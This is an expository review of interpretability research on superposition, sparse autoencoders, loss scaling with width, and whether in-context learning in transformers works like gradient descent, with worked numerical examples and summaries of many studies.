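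In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month names formed a circle in calendar order. This circle is already in the data, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The principal components of the month columns alone show it. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the months are in "linear superposition", meaning that they overlap but can be read without a ReLU. The test is fairly weak, because months that overlapped only slightly would also pass it.

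The word "Beatles" provides more direct evidence. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly reproduced it. In real passages, its R² was above 0.5, and the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. Words associated with the band push the output up, and the negative bias keeps it from reaching 1 in passages about the band that do not contain the name. The network reconstructed "Christmas" alone as 0.2 instead of 1, and the other words again improved the reconstruction in 81% of samples. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

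Suppression still appears to be important. In an 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it. Some of the 522 may have reached that threshold because they nearly had a dimension to themselves, rather than because other words helped reconstruct them.

When each input covered more text, fewer principal components were needed to account for most of the variation, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output. Joining 20 lines or paragraphs into one input therefore favours helpful interference. But the main patterns also appeared with ten records per input from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. A two-layer transformer also produced clusters and a circle of months, but its task was to report which words had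 already occurred in the text, which is closer to the toy task than to predicting the next word.

### From a circle to antipodal pairs

In a simpler experiment with 12 artificial "months", Prieto and colleagues trained networks with and without a ReLU at different bottleneck sizes. They generated each input by choosing a point on the calendar circle and making nearby months likely to be active and distant ones unlikely.

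| Dimensions | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circle | Circle |
| 6 to 10 | Circle | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | A separate dimension for each feature | A separate dimension for each feature |

The change occurs at six dimensions because the twelve features form six pairs, and six dimensions are just enough to give each pair its own dimension. Months on opposite sides of the calendar make good partners because they are seldom active together. With fewer dimensions, the pairs would interfere with one another. A similar change occurs when a figure of eight or a sphere replaces the circle.

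Besides their correlations, the artificial months differ from the 2022 data in density. With the default settings in the appendix, about four of the 12 are active in an average input, which is far from sparse. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features shift towards principal components as they become active more often. The circle that appears below six dimensions may therefore depend on density as well as correlation.

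In the WikiText networks, different groups of words changed arrangement at different bottleneck sizes. As the bottleneck widened, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals from I to X, which are rarer, still formed an ordered curve. A study of a single bottleneck size could report either arrangement as typical, depending on which words it included.

### When correlated features keep apart

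Elhage and colleagues had also tested correlated features, with a different result. When there was room, their networks tended to make features that always occurred together perpendicular. With less room, the networks placed the two features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

Much of the difference comes from the data. In the 2022 experiment, two linked features were always active together, but their values were independent, so the network needed a second direction to store the difference between them. In the word data, every active feature has the value 1, and thousands of words share a small number of broad patterns. Prieto and colleagues note that the linked pairs in the 2022 experiment had no such shared patterns, because every principal component carried a substantial part of the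 variation.

The task also affects how features are packed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to choose which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When evidence for a pair of classes occurred together, the networks represented the two classes in perpendicular directions. Interference between them is harmful in this task because evidence for one class would also raise the score of its closest rival.

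These networks had no ReLU, yet they fitted six classes into two dimensions. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and the cross-entropy loss rewards choosing the correct class rather than copying the input exactly. So the rule that a linear network cannot use superposition holds for the squared error used in the 2022 model, but not for every loss.

Stevinson and colleagues also measured how much the arrangement depends on the random seed. They trained ten networks on each kind of data and, for all 45 pairs, compared the two networks' angles between class directions. A similarity of 1 means the angles follow the same pattern. With "global" correlation, the classes have a circular order, and neighbouring classes tend to be active together.

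| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Correlated in pairs | Globally correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

With uncorrelated data, classes become neighbours by chance, whereas global correlation largely fixes the arrangement. This affects whether adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer, carry over from one network to another. An attack designed for one network worked on another in 5% of cases with uncorrelated data and 98% with global correlation.

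The same study also tested weight decay outside the toy setting, in vision transformers trained to classify images without an added bottleneck. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6. Strong weight decay can thus create a bottleneck that the architecture does not have. These models only had to distinguish ten classes, so the result is weak evidence about language models, which have to represent far more.

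### Circles from data and circles from computation

Co-occurrence cannot explain the circles in modular addition, because every pair of numbers appears at most once, so no number appears with 3 more often than any other. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature to account for both kinds of circle. A *presence-coding* feature indicates whether something is present, such as whether the current word is "cat". A *value-coding* feature stores a quantity that a linear map can recover, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

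Presence-coding features have no inherent order. When the months form a circle in the WikiText networks, it is because their co-occurrences follow a circular pattern and the network has too few dimensions. The circle disappears when the bottleneck is wide enough. Value-coding features produce a shape even when the network has plenty of dimensions. For example, if a network needs cos θ and sin θ for a calculation, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

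The researchers tested value coding with modular addition and a geography task. In the geography task, a network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and predicted which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. No pair of cities or numbers was repeated. A linear probe trained on the embeddings of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then removed parts of the embeddings and measured accuracy.

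| Part of the embeddings kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but accounted for most of the accuracy, so the networks were using these coordinates and angles to compute their answers.

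Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing a network's circle with the co-occurrences in the data to find out which kind of circle it is. If neighboring items on the circle also tend to appear together in the data, the data may have produced the circle, whereas if the items are uncorrelated, the network probably uses the circle for a calculation. The comparison is less useful when both explanations predict the same shape. For example, month names co-occur in a circular pattern in text, but a circle would also be useful for working out which month comes six months after August. In such cases, it is more informative to intervene by removing the circle, which should damage the calculation if the network uses the circle for it.

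Llama 3.1 8B represents month names on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers questions about months by first adding in decimal. The circle could therefore mostly reflect how people write about months, although the model might still use it to turn the total back into a month. No one has directly tested either possibility yet.

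## Which predictions of the superposition model hold in language models?

The 2022 toy model of superposition compresses many features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs them as well as it can. If LLMs store features in a similar way, wider models should have less interference and lower loss, a suitable algorithm should be able to recover individual features from the activations, and the feature directions should form recognizable shapes. LLM losses do fall with width about as predicted, although interference may not be the cause. Researchers have extracted many meaningful features, but their main tool makes systematic errors when features are correlated. The shapes found in LLMs mostly differ from those in the toy model.

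### Loss and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the 2022 model to study how the loss depends on the width m, the number of dimensions. Their largest networks had 10,240 independent features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Some features occurred more often than others, and in one version the frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this rule, with α close to 1.

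Varying the weight decay changed how many features the network represented while the data stayed the same. Strong weight decay left only about m features with a direction vector of length close to 1 and shrank the other vectors almost to zero (weak superposition). Negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every vector towards 1, made the network represent all the features (strong superposition).

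Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out:

L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

Here 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature's value. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the sum falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between vectors. Suppose n vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, and the matrix G = WᵀW contains their overlaps. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries of G, is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives

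mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When a model represents n features in m dimensions and n is much larger than m, the minimum mean squared overlap between feature vectors is close to 1/m. Each overlap causes a false signal, and the square of that signal enters the loss. If the overlaps stay near this minimum, the loss falls as 1/m, so doubling the width m halves it.

In the trained toy networks, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three quite different frequency distributions, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. It fell faster than 1/m when a few features were far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5).

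To compare this with LLMs, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and the unembedding matrix as W. They examined four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of clearly nonzero length, although the vocabularies are much larger than the widths, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the losses on four collections of text with

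L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ could differ for each model family and collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlaps are weak evidence, because randomly chosen vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The exponent is stronger evidence, but it does not separate the effect of width from that of depth. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as the width to the power 2.52. At constant depth the power would be about 2, so the wider models were also deeper. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of LLMs also falls inversely with depth, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out.

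Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, therefore fitted separate terms for training time τ, width m and depth ℓ:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

The formula fits the Chinchilla losses well, with the amount of training data in place of τ. Pythia has too few model sizes for a firm conclusion about width and depth. In the Farseer family, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. Liu and Gore also fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the constants, so their fit shows that the data are compatible with 1/m but does not rule out other exponents.

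The power law could instead come from the data. If some skills or facts are much more common than others, and a model learns the common ones first, the loss can fall as a power law without any interference. A more direct test would change the overlaps in language models of the same width and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. Until someone does this, the proposed cause remains untested, although the relation between width and loss has support in LLMs.

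### Does a narrow model drop some features?

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found that the toy model needs a certain width before it represents every feature. They used 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors near zero. These networks also used superposition, because the first group contained more features than the network had dimensions. As the width increased, the near-zero group shrank and then disappeared.

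The change depends on which of two errors is smaller. Let E be the average number of active features and n the total number. With the feature values used in the study, the average loss per feature is approximately

(4/3) · E/n if the network drops the features

(2/3) · (E²/(nm)) · log(n/E) if it represents them all

Only the second loss falls as the width m grows, because wider networks have less interference. The two losses become comparable at a critical width of order E log(n/E), about 265 in this example, up to a constant factor. The loss hardly depends on m well below the critical width and falls as 1/m well above it. When features differ in frequency, the network drops the rarest ones first, and the critical width is larger.

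*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) provides the closest test in a language model. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024, and they estimated its features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. At a middle layer they counted 28,665 features, of which 218 were active on average. Their formula for the critical width, also E log(n/E), gives 1,065.

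They trained students with widths of 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024, all below this value, so the experiment could not show a change at the critical width. The final loss fell steadily from 1.320 to 0.586 as width increased. After the researchers rescaled the predicted losses and added a constant, the predictions closely matched the observed losses (R² = 0.993), but the fit uses only five points. The constant accounts for nearly all of the widest student's loss, so something other than dropped features causes most of that loss.

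The feature count is also uncertain, because the SAE had room for 32,768 features and a larger one might well have found more. Sarkar and Deka trained probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about law, and accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points in the narrowest student. They did not check whether particular features disappeared from the narrow students, so the transition from partial to full representation remains untested in LLMs.

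By this estimate, Pythia-410M would need a width of 1,065 to represent all its features, slightly more than its actual width of 1,024. Liu and colleagues concluded that the Pythia models represent everything, but they counted tokens, whereas this estimate is based on SAE features. The theory also gives the critical width only up to a constant factor, so a difference this small doesn't show that the model is too narrow.

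### Why weight decay has opposite effects

Strong weight decay removed superposition in the networks of Liu and colleagues. For the same reason, weight decay made related words overlap more and form clearer clusters in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on lists of words from real text.

Weight decay favours projecting the data onto the m directions in which they vary most, because this projection has a total squared weight of only m. If the features are independent, these directions are the m features that vary most, so the network gives each of them its own dimension and drops the rest. If the features are correlated, the directions are mixtures of many features, so the same projection makes related features overlap.

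With 10,000 independent features of equal variance, any 200 directions capture only 2% of the variation, so mixing features captures no more than using 200 single features. Words in real text occur in groups, so 200 mixtures can capture much more of the variation.

The two studies also define a represented feature differently. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented only if its vector is longer than 1/2. When 200 dimensions hold 10,000 correlated features in the way just described, the squared lengths add up to 200, so at most 800 vectors can be that long. At least 92% of the features would therefore count as missing, even if the network could reconstruct many of them with the help of related features.

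*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* suggests that LLMs might train better with less weight decay, because weight decay suppresses superposition. That reasoning assumes that features are independent. Features in text are strongly correlated, and weight decay may then change the kind of superposition rather than remove it. Neither group varied weight decay in a language model.

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

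The toy model also gave researchers a reason to think that they could find an LLM's features without knowing them in advance. Suppose an activation vector h is approximately a sum of feature directions,

h ≈ Σ f_i w_i

where only a few of the values f_i are nonzero. One can then search for a dictionary of directions that rebuilds every activation from as few entries as possible. An SAE does this with two layers:

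z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training lowers the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

The columns of D are the candidate feature directions. The entries z_j, usually called latents, estimate how strongly each feature is present. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. The SAE reverses the toy model's mapping from features to activations.

In the mathematics of sparse signals, about k log(d/k) dimensions are enough to recover any k active features out of d, if the directions are known and suitably spread out. Recovery is harder for an SAE because it must also learn the directions. As Shi and colleagues stress, different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations equally well, so accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

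In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4. The method produced interpretable features in these large production models but left part of the activations unexplained. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer. OpenAI found that reconstruction error fell with dictionary size as a power law plus a constant.

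A similar fit for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, puts the unexplained share of the variance at

0.186 + 2.708 / (number of latents)^0.317

The formula gives an unexplained share of 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If it holds beyond the tested sizes, even an unlimited dictionary would leave nearly 19% unexplained. The remainder could be information that isn't sparse or a result of the limits of SAE training.

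Another experiment by the OpenAI team suggests that the sparse picture is at least partly right. The error fell as a power of dictionary size, with an exponent of 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small but only 0.04 for random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension. Real activations therefore have structure that a larger dictionary can capture and that random vectors mostly lack.

### Errors that occur even with independent features

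The sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate features even when the features are uncorrelated. If a single feature with value f is active and the SAE has found its direction exactly, training minimizes (f − z)² + λz, where z is the SAE's estimate of f and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at z = f − λ/2.

SAEs can also fail to find the directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions (with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, no type recovered more than 43%,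 and two of them found almost only the most frequent features. The artificial features were uncorrelated, so the training method or the unequal frequencies must have caused these failures.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models. They kept some of the SAE's directions at or near their random starting values and trained the rest as usual. In one test, a language model reads a description of a latent and predicts when the latent will be active. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. In another test, the researchers edited facts by changing latents, and the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. In a different test, however, an SAE with a frozen random dictionary was much worse than a trained one at controlling which of two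 names GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence.

SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights are another useful control. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that predicts chess moves, because the true position of the pieces is known. They reconstructed the board from SAE latents with a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. SAEs trained on a random transformer scored 0.01, so the SAEs trained on the chess model had picked up something that the model had learned. However, linear probes reached 0.98, so these SAEs missed information available in the activations.

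The same control gives a less clear answer in language models. On one benchmark that measures how well latents separate concepts, SAEs scored higher on a random transformer than on the trained one. But the score depends on how well probes work on each model, and probes worked much worse on the random transformer, so the higher score does not prove that the SAEs found better features there.

### Errors caused by correlated features

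The sparsity term rewards an SAE for using few latents. If features are independent and rare, this usually favours a separate latent for each feature. If features are correlated, an SAE can use fewer latents by combining features.

Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, have the value 1 when active, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With a separate latent for each feature, the squared error is 1 whenever both are active. If the SAE replaces B's latent with one that points halfway between A and B, the error is 0 when both are active and 1/2 when only B is active. The mixed latent gives a lower average error if A is active in more than a third of the inputs where B is active. If the features are independent, A must be active in more than a third of all inputs, so it cannot be a rare feature.

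The number of latents that an SAE may activate can determine whether a latent corresponds to one feature or several, though researchers often treat this setting as a simple trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features. Allowing too many also produced bad mixtures, and nobody knows the correct number for an LLM.

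A related problem, absorption, arises when one feature implies another, as when every text about dogs is also about animals. Suppose the activation for such a text is the sum of an "animal" direction and a perpendicular "dog" direction, each of length 1. Using a separate latent for each direction adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single latent that points in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "dog" latent that includes the animal direction, and the "animal" latent stays at zero for texts about dogs, so a detector based on the "animal" latent would miss those texts.

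Larger dictionaries can make absorption worse, because they have room for more specific latents. A benchmark of more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M compared dictionaries with about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. For every type of SAE, the larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and descriptions. They also had more absorption, except in Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

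Mixing and absorption are the clearest practical errors caused by assuming that features are independent. Correlations cause another problem if the LLM itself merges related features, as the networks trained on word lists partly do. The model may then lack the separate direction for each feature that an SAE is meant to find. Prieto and colleagues suggest testing SAEs on their word networks, where the features are known and the correlations come from real text.

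### Polygons, clusters and curves

The 2022 toy networks arranged independent features in antipodal pairs, triangles, pentagons and similar shapes. In reports on LLMs, by contrast, SAE directions for related concepts tend to lie close together, and some sets of concepts, such as the months, form circles.

The size of the toy networks may be one reason for the difference. Guo and colleagues note that specific shapes appear when there are only a few features and dimensions. When there are many of both, theoretical work usually treats the vectors as nearly perpendicular, with small overlaps like those between random directions. The data are another reason, because the same kind of network forms clusters and circles when its inputs are words from real text. The polygons therefore look like an artifact of small networks with independent features, although no one has ruled out that they occur somewhere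 in an LLM.

Clustering is consistent with the finding that token vectors have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, as random vectors would. A model with 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs of tokens, so each token's nearest neighbours have little effect on the average. If each token had 20 near neighbours with a squared overlap of 0.25, they would add only 0.0001 to the average. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, 1/m is 0.001, so the clusters would raise the average by a tenth.

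Much of the evidence for clusters comes from SAEs, which can split one feature of a model into several latents. These latents would presumably point in similar directions, so some clusters may come from the SAE rather than from the language model. The clusters in the toy networks do not have this problem, since researchers can read the direction of each word from the weights.

Circles conflict more directly with the 2022 model, in which every feature has one direction and a single number for its strength. A position on a circle needs two numbers, a cosine and a sine, which cannot vary independently because their squares add up to 1. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) reported such circles for days of the week and months in language models. Shi and colleagues also cite a study of a counting task in which a language model represented the number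 of characters along a curve. They caution that these examples do not show how common such features are.

An SAE can still approximate a circle, but only by covering it with separate latents. Twelve evenly spaced directions, with one active at a time, can reconstruct any point on a circle with a squared error of at most 7% of the point's squared length. A researcher would then see twelve apparently separate features and might not notice that they form a single structure.

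The months could be twelve overlapping features, as in the word networks, or one two-dimensional feature. If they are one feature, positions between two months should also affect the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Changing the training data, as Fu and colleagues did for numbers, would show whether the circle disappears when neighbouring months no longer occur together.

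## Do language models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent?

Given the prompt "cold: hot, big: small, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late". This is in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the error.

Early tests on pretrained language models contradict the simplest version of the claim that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. Much of the support for this claim came from toy models in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), where an attention layer makes the same prediction that a small linear model would make after a training step on the examples in the prompt. The mathematics is correct, and trained toy networks match it closely,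 but the match depends on modeling choices that differ from those in LLMs.

### One attention layer, one training step

The toy task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = Wx_i, followed by a query x_q, and the network has to output Wx_q. The matrix W changes from prompt to prompt, so the network must infer W from the pairs.

Gradient descent would start from some guess W₀ and lower the squared error

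L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

One step of size η changes the guess by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

and the prediction for the query becomes (W₀ + ΔW)x_q.

A linear attention layer can compute the same prediction. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so each position takes in the values v_i in proportion to the raw scores k_i·q. Von Oswald and colleagues put each pair into a single token (x_i, y_i) and chose the weights as follows:

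- The key and the query are the x part of the token.
- The value is the current error, W₀x_i − y_i, which the head writes into the y part.
- The output matrix multiplies everything by η/N.

The layer then adds

(η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_q) = −ΔW x_q

to the y part of the query token. If that part starts at −W₀x_q, it ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x_q, and reversing the sign gives the prediction. The layer never stores a new W. It directly computes what the new W would predict.

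Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4.

| Pair | Value (0·x − y) | Score (x·3) | Value times score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives −6, and reversing the sign gives 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result. The slope of the error at weight 0 is ½(−2·1 − 4·2) = −5, so the weight moves from 0 to 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

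The answer is exactly right only because a step size of 0.4 suits these inputs. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step size would give a weight of 4 and a prediction of 12 instead of 6. A trained layer has fixed weights and therefore a fixed step size, which can only be chosen to work well on average.

### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs, in which each x had ten entries. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction too. On test inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

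This agreement comes partly from the architecture. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one such step, so a well-trained layer is likely to implement that step.

Deeper networks did something different. With two or five layers, they made smaller errors than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant in which every layer also changes the inputs,

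x_j ← (I − γXXᵀ)x_j

where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt. This makes the inputs vary more evenly across directions, so that later steps make faster progress. For the five-layer network, the researchers fitted a separate step size and a separate γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The fit was very close, but "gradient descent" now meant a family of algorithms with parameters tuned to match the network.

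### Joined pairs and missing softmax

Text does not normally present a question and its answer in one token. When von Oswald and colleagues placed x and y in successive tokens, a two-layer network took about ten times as long to train and matched only one gradient step instead of two. The first layer had learned to copy each y back into the earlier token of its x, which left only the second layer to do the regression. Most LLMs cannot copy backwards because their attention is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. They would have to copy x into the token of y instead.

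The two-layer network learned to copy only when its first layer used softmax. In the regression step, however, softmax hurt, because a softmax head can only return a weighted average of the values. For the query 0 in the example above, the correct answer is 0, but both scores are 0, so both weights are ½ and the head returns 3, the average of the two labels. None of the tuning the researchers tried made a single softmax head match one gradient step.

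Two softmax heads came much closer. For small scores s_i with average s̄, the softmax weights are approximately

(1 + s_i − s̄)/N

If a second head has the opposite scores and the network subtracts its output, the 1 cancels and the combined weights are 2(s_i − s̄)/N. These are the weights of a gradient step with the average score subtracted. Von Oswald and colleagues saw roughly this kind of cancellation in their trained weights. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) also found that the output weights of trained softmax heads sum to zero, and that together the heads approximate a "debiased" gradient descent predictor. Softmax therefore changes the algorithm but preserves much of it. Layer normalization also made the match to gradient descent worse.

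### Training on the test task

Researchers trained the toy networks directly on the skill they later measured. Every training prompt was a regression problem with a new W, so memorizing any particular W would not have helped, and the loss depended only on the answer to the query. An LLM, by contrast, develops its ability to use examples as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. It may also have learned many of the tasks before seeing the prompt. In the prompt about opposites, the examples may mainly indicate which of these tasks to perform.

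### Causal attention makes order matter

The original construction lets each example use information from all the others. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes causal attention, where each example can use only itself and earlier ones. This makes no difference in a one-layer network, because the query comes last and can use every example. From the second layer on, the errors stored with the early examples are less accurate, because the first layer could correct them using only a few examples.

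Ding and colleagues proved that with the same weights and more and more layers, full attention approaches the least-squares solution, the W with the smallest total squared error. Causal attention instead approaches the result of online gradient descent, which uses one example at a time:

w ← w − (w x_j − y_j) x_jᵀ / ‖x_j‖²

The step size in online gradient descent does not shrink, so the latest example always has a strong influence. The effect is clearest when no single weight fits every pair, as with (1, 3) and (2, 4). Least squares gives a weight of 2.2 in either order and predicts 6.6 for the query 3. Online gradient descent moves to weight 3 after the first pair and to 2 after the second, so it predicts 6. In the reverse order, it ends at 3 and predicts 9.

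Causal attention also did worse in ordinary softmax transformers that Ding and colleagues trained on regression. With 24 layers, the mean squared error was 0.016 with causal attention and 0.0025 with full attention among the examples. They also pretrained versions of the language model T5 with each kind of attention. With five examples in the prompt, the largest model with full attention answered 39.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 30.5% for its causal counterpart. The T5 result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that either model performs gradient descent, because full attention also lets a model use the end of a question when processing its beginning, which could help with any method.

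### One matrix or two

An attention score depends on the key matrix and the query matrix only through their product:

k_i·q_j = (W_K e_i)·(W_Q e_j) = e_iᵀ (W_Kᵀ W_Q) e_j

Theorists often merge the key and query matrices into one so that there are fewer weights to analyse, but real transformers keep them separate. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed that merging them changes how a network learns, even when it doesn't change what the network can compute.

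Let β = (1/N) Σ y_i x_i, which is 5 in the first worked example. The predictions of the two versions, summed over heads h, are

merged: Σ v_h βᵀU_h x_q

separate: Σ v_h (βᵀk_h)(q_hᵀx_q)

Here v_h is a single number, U_h is the merged matrix, and k_h and q_h are vectors. This is the simplest separate version, in which each head's key and query matrices have rank 1.

When training starts from small weights, the loss of the merged version stays flat and then falls once, abruptly. In the separate version, the loss falls in stages, one for each direction in which the inputs vary, starting with the direction of greatest variance. In one experiment, the inputs had four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt contained 31 pairs. The theory gives plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 before a final loss of 0.14, and the measured curves matched these values well.

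The difference arises because a full matrix U_h can grow in all directions together, whereas a rank-1 head can represent only one direction. While such a head is small, its weight along a direction with variance λ grows roughly as

dv/dt ∝ λ²v²

The time the network takes to learn a direction with variance λ is proportional to 1/λ². From equally small starting weights, a direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4. If training stops at an intermediate plateau, the network performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far.

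Both versions reach the same final solution. If Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, they predict

βᵀ (Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹ x_q

This is one gradient step from zero with a separate step size for each direction. The network learns these step sizes from the training data as a whole and does not recalculate them for each prompt. Examining only the finished networks would show the same algorithm in both and miss that one learned it suddenly and the other gradually.

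The separate version is closer to real transformers, but rank 1 is an extreme case. In heads of higher rank, once one direction has grown, the others in the same head follow quickly. With eight directions and heads of rank 4, only two clear plateaus remained. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest ones the loss fell smoothly. Zhang and colleagues also found the contrast between one drop in loss and several when they restored the softmax, so it is not an artifact of linear attention.

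*Focus and Dilution* (2026) supports the account of learning in stages, reporting that attention trained from small starting weights often learns this way. But the optimizer matters too, since *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that all heads learned at the same time under a theoretical counterpart of the Muon optimizer. Zhang and colleagues did not test their account during the pretraining of a language model.

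Merging the matrices remains common in theoretical work. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) merges them but keeps the softmax, and notes that merging can markedly change how a model learns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also drops the softmax. Such models may describe the final solution correctly, but they are unreliable for predicting whether a real transformer acquires the ability suddenly or in stages.

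### Early tests on pretrained models

In 2023, Dai and colleagues made the much stronger claim that examples in a prompt change a pretrained language model's internal activations in much the same way as fine-tuning the model on those examples. Two studies soon challenged this. Both used models that are small and weak by current standards, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on models with 1.3 billion parameters. The main measure was the cosine similarity between two changes in the attention layers' output, one caused by the examples and the other by fine-tuning. The paper added a control, a transformer with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so its scores show how much similarity arises for other reasons. On four of five data sets,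 the random network scored at least as high as the trained one. On a set of film reviews, the random network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05.

The original measure was also flawed because it rescaled the activations to length 1 before subtracting the starting point. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated changes could then score 0.25. A corrected measure based on attention patterns gave the claim more support. The trained model scored higher on three of the five data sets, in one case by 0.31 to 0.05.

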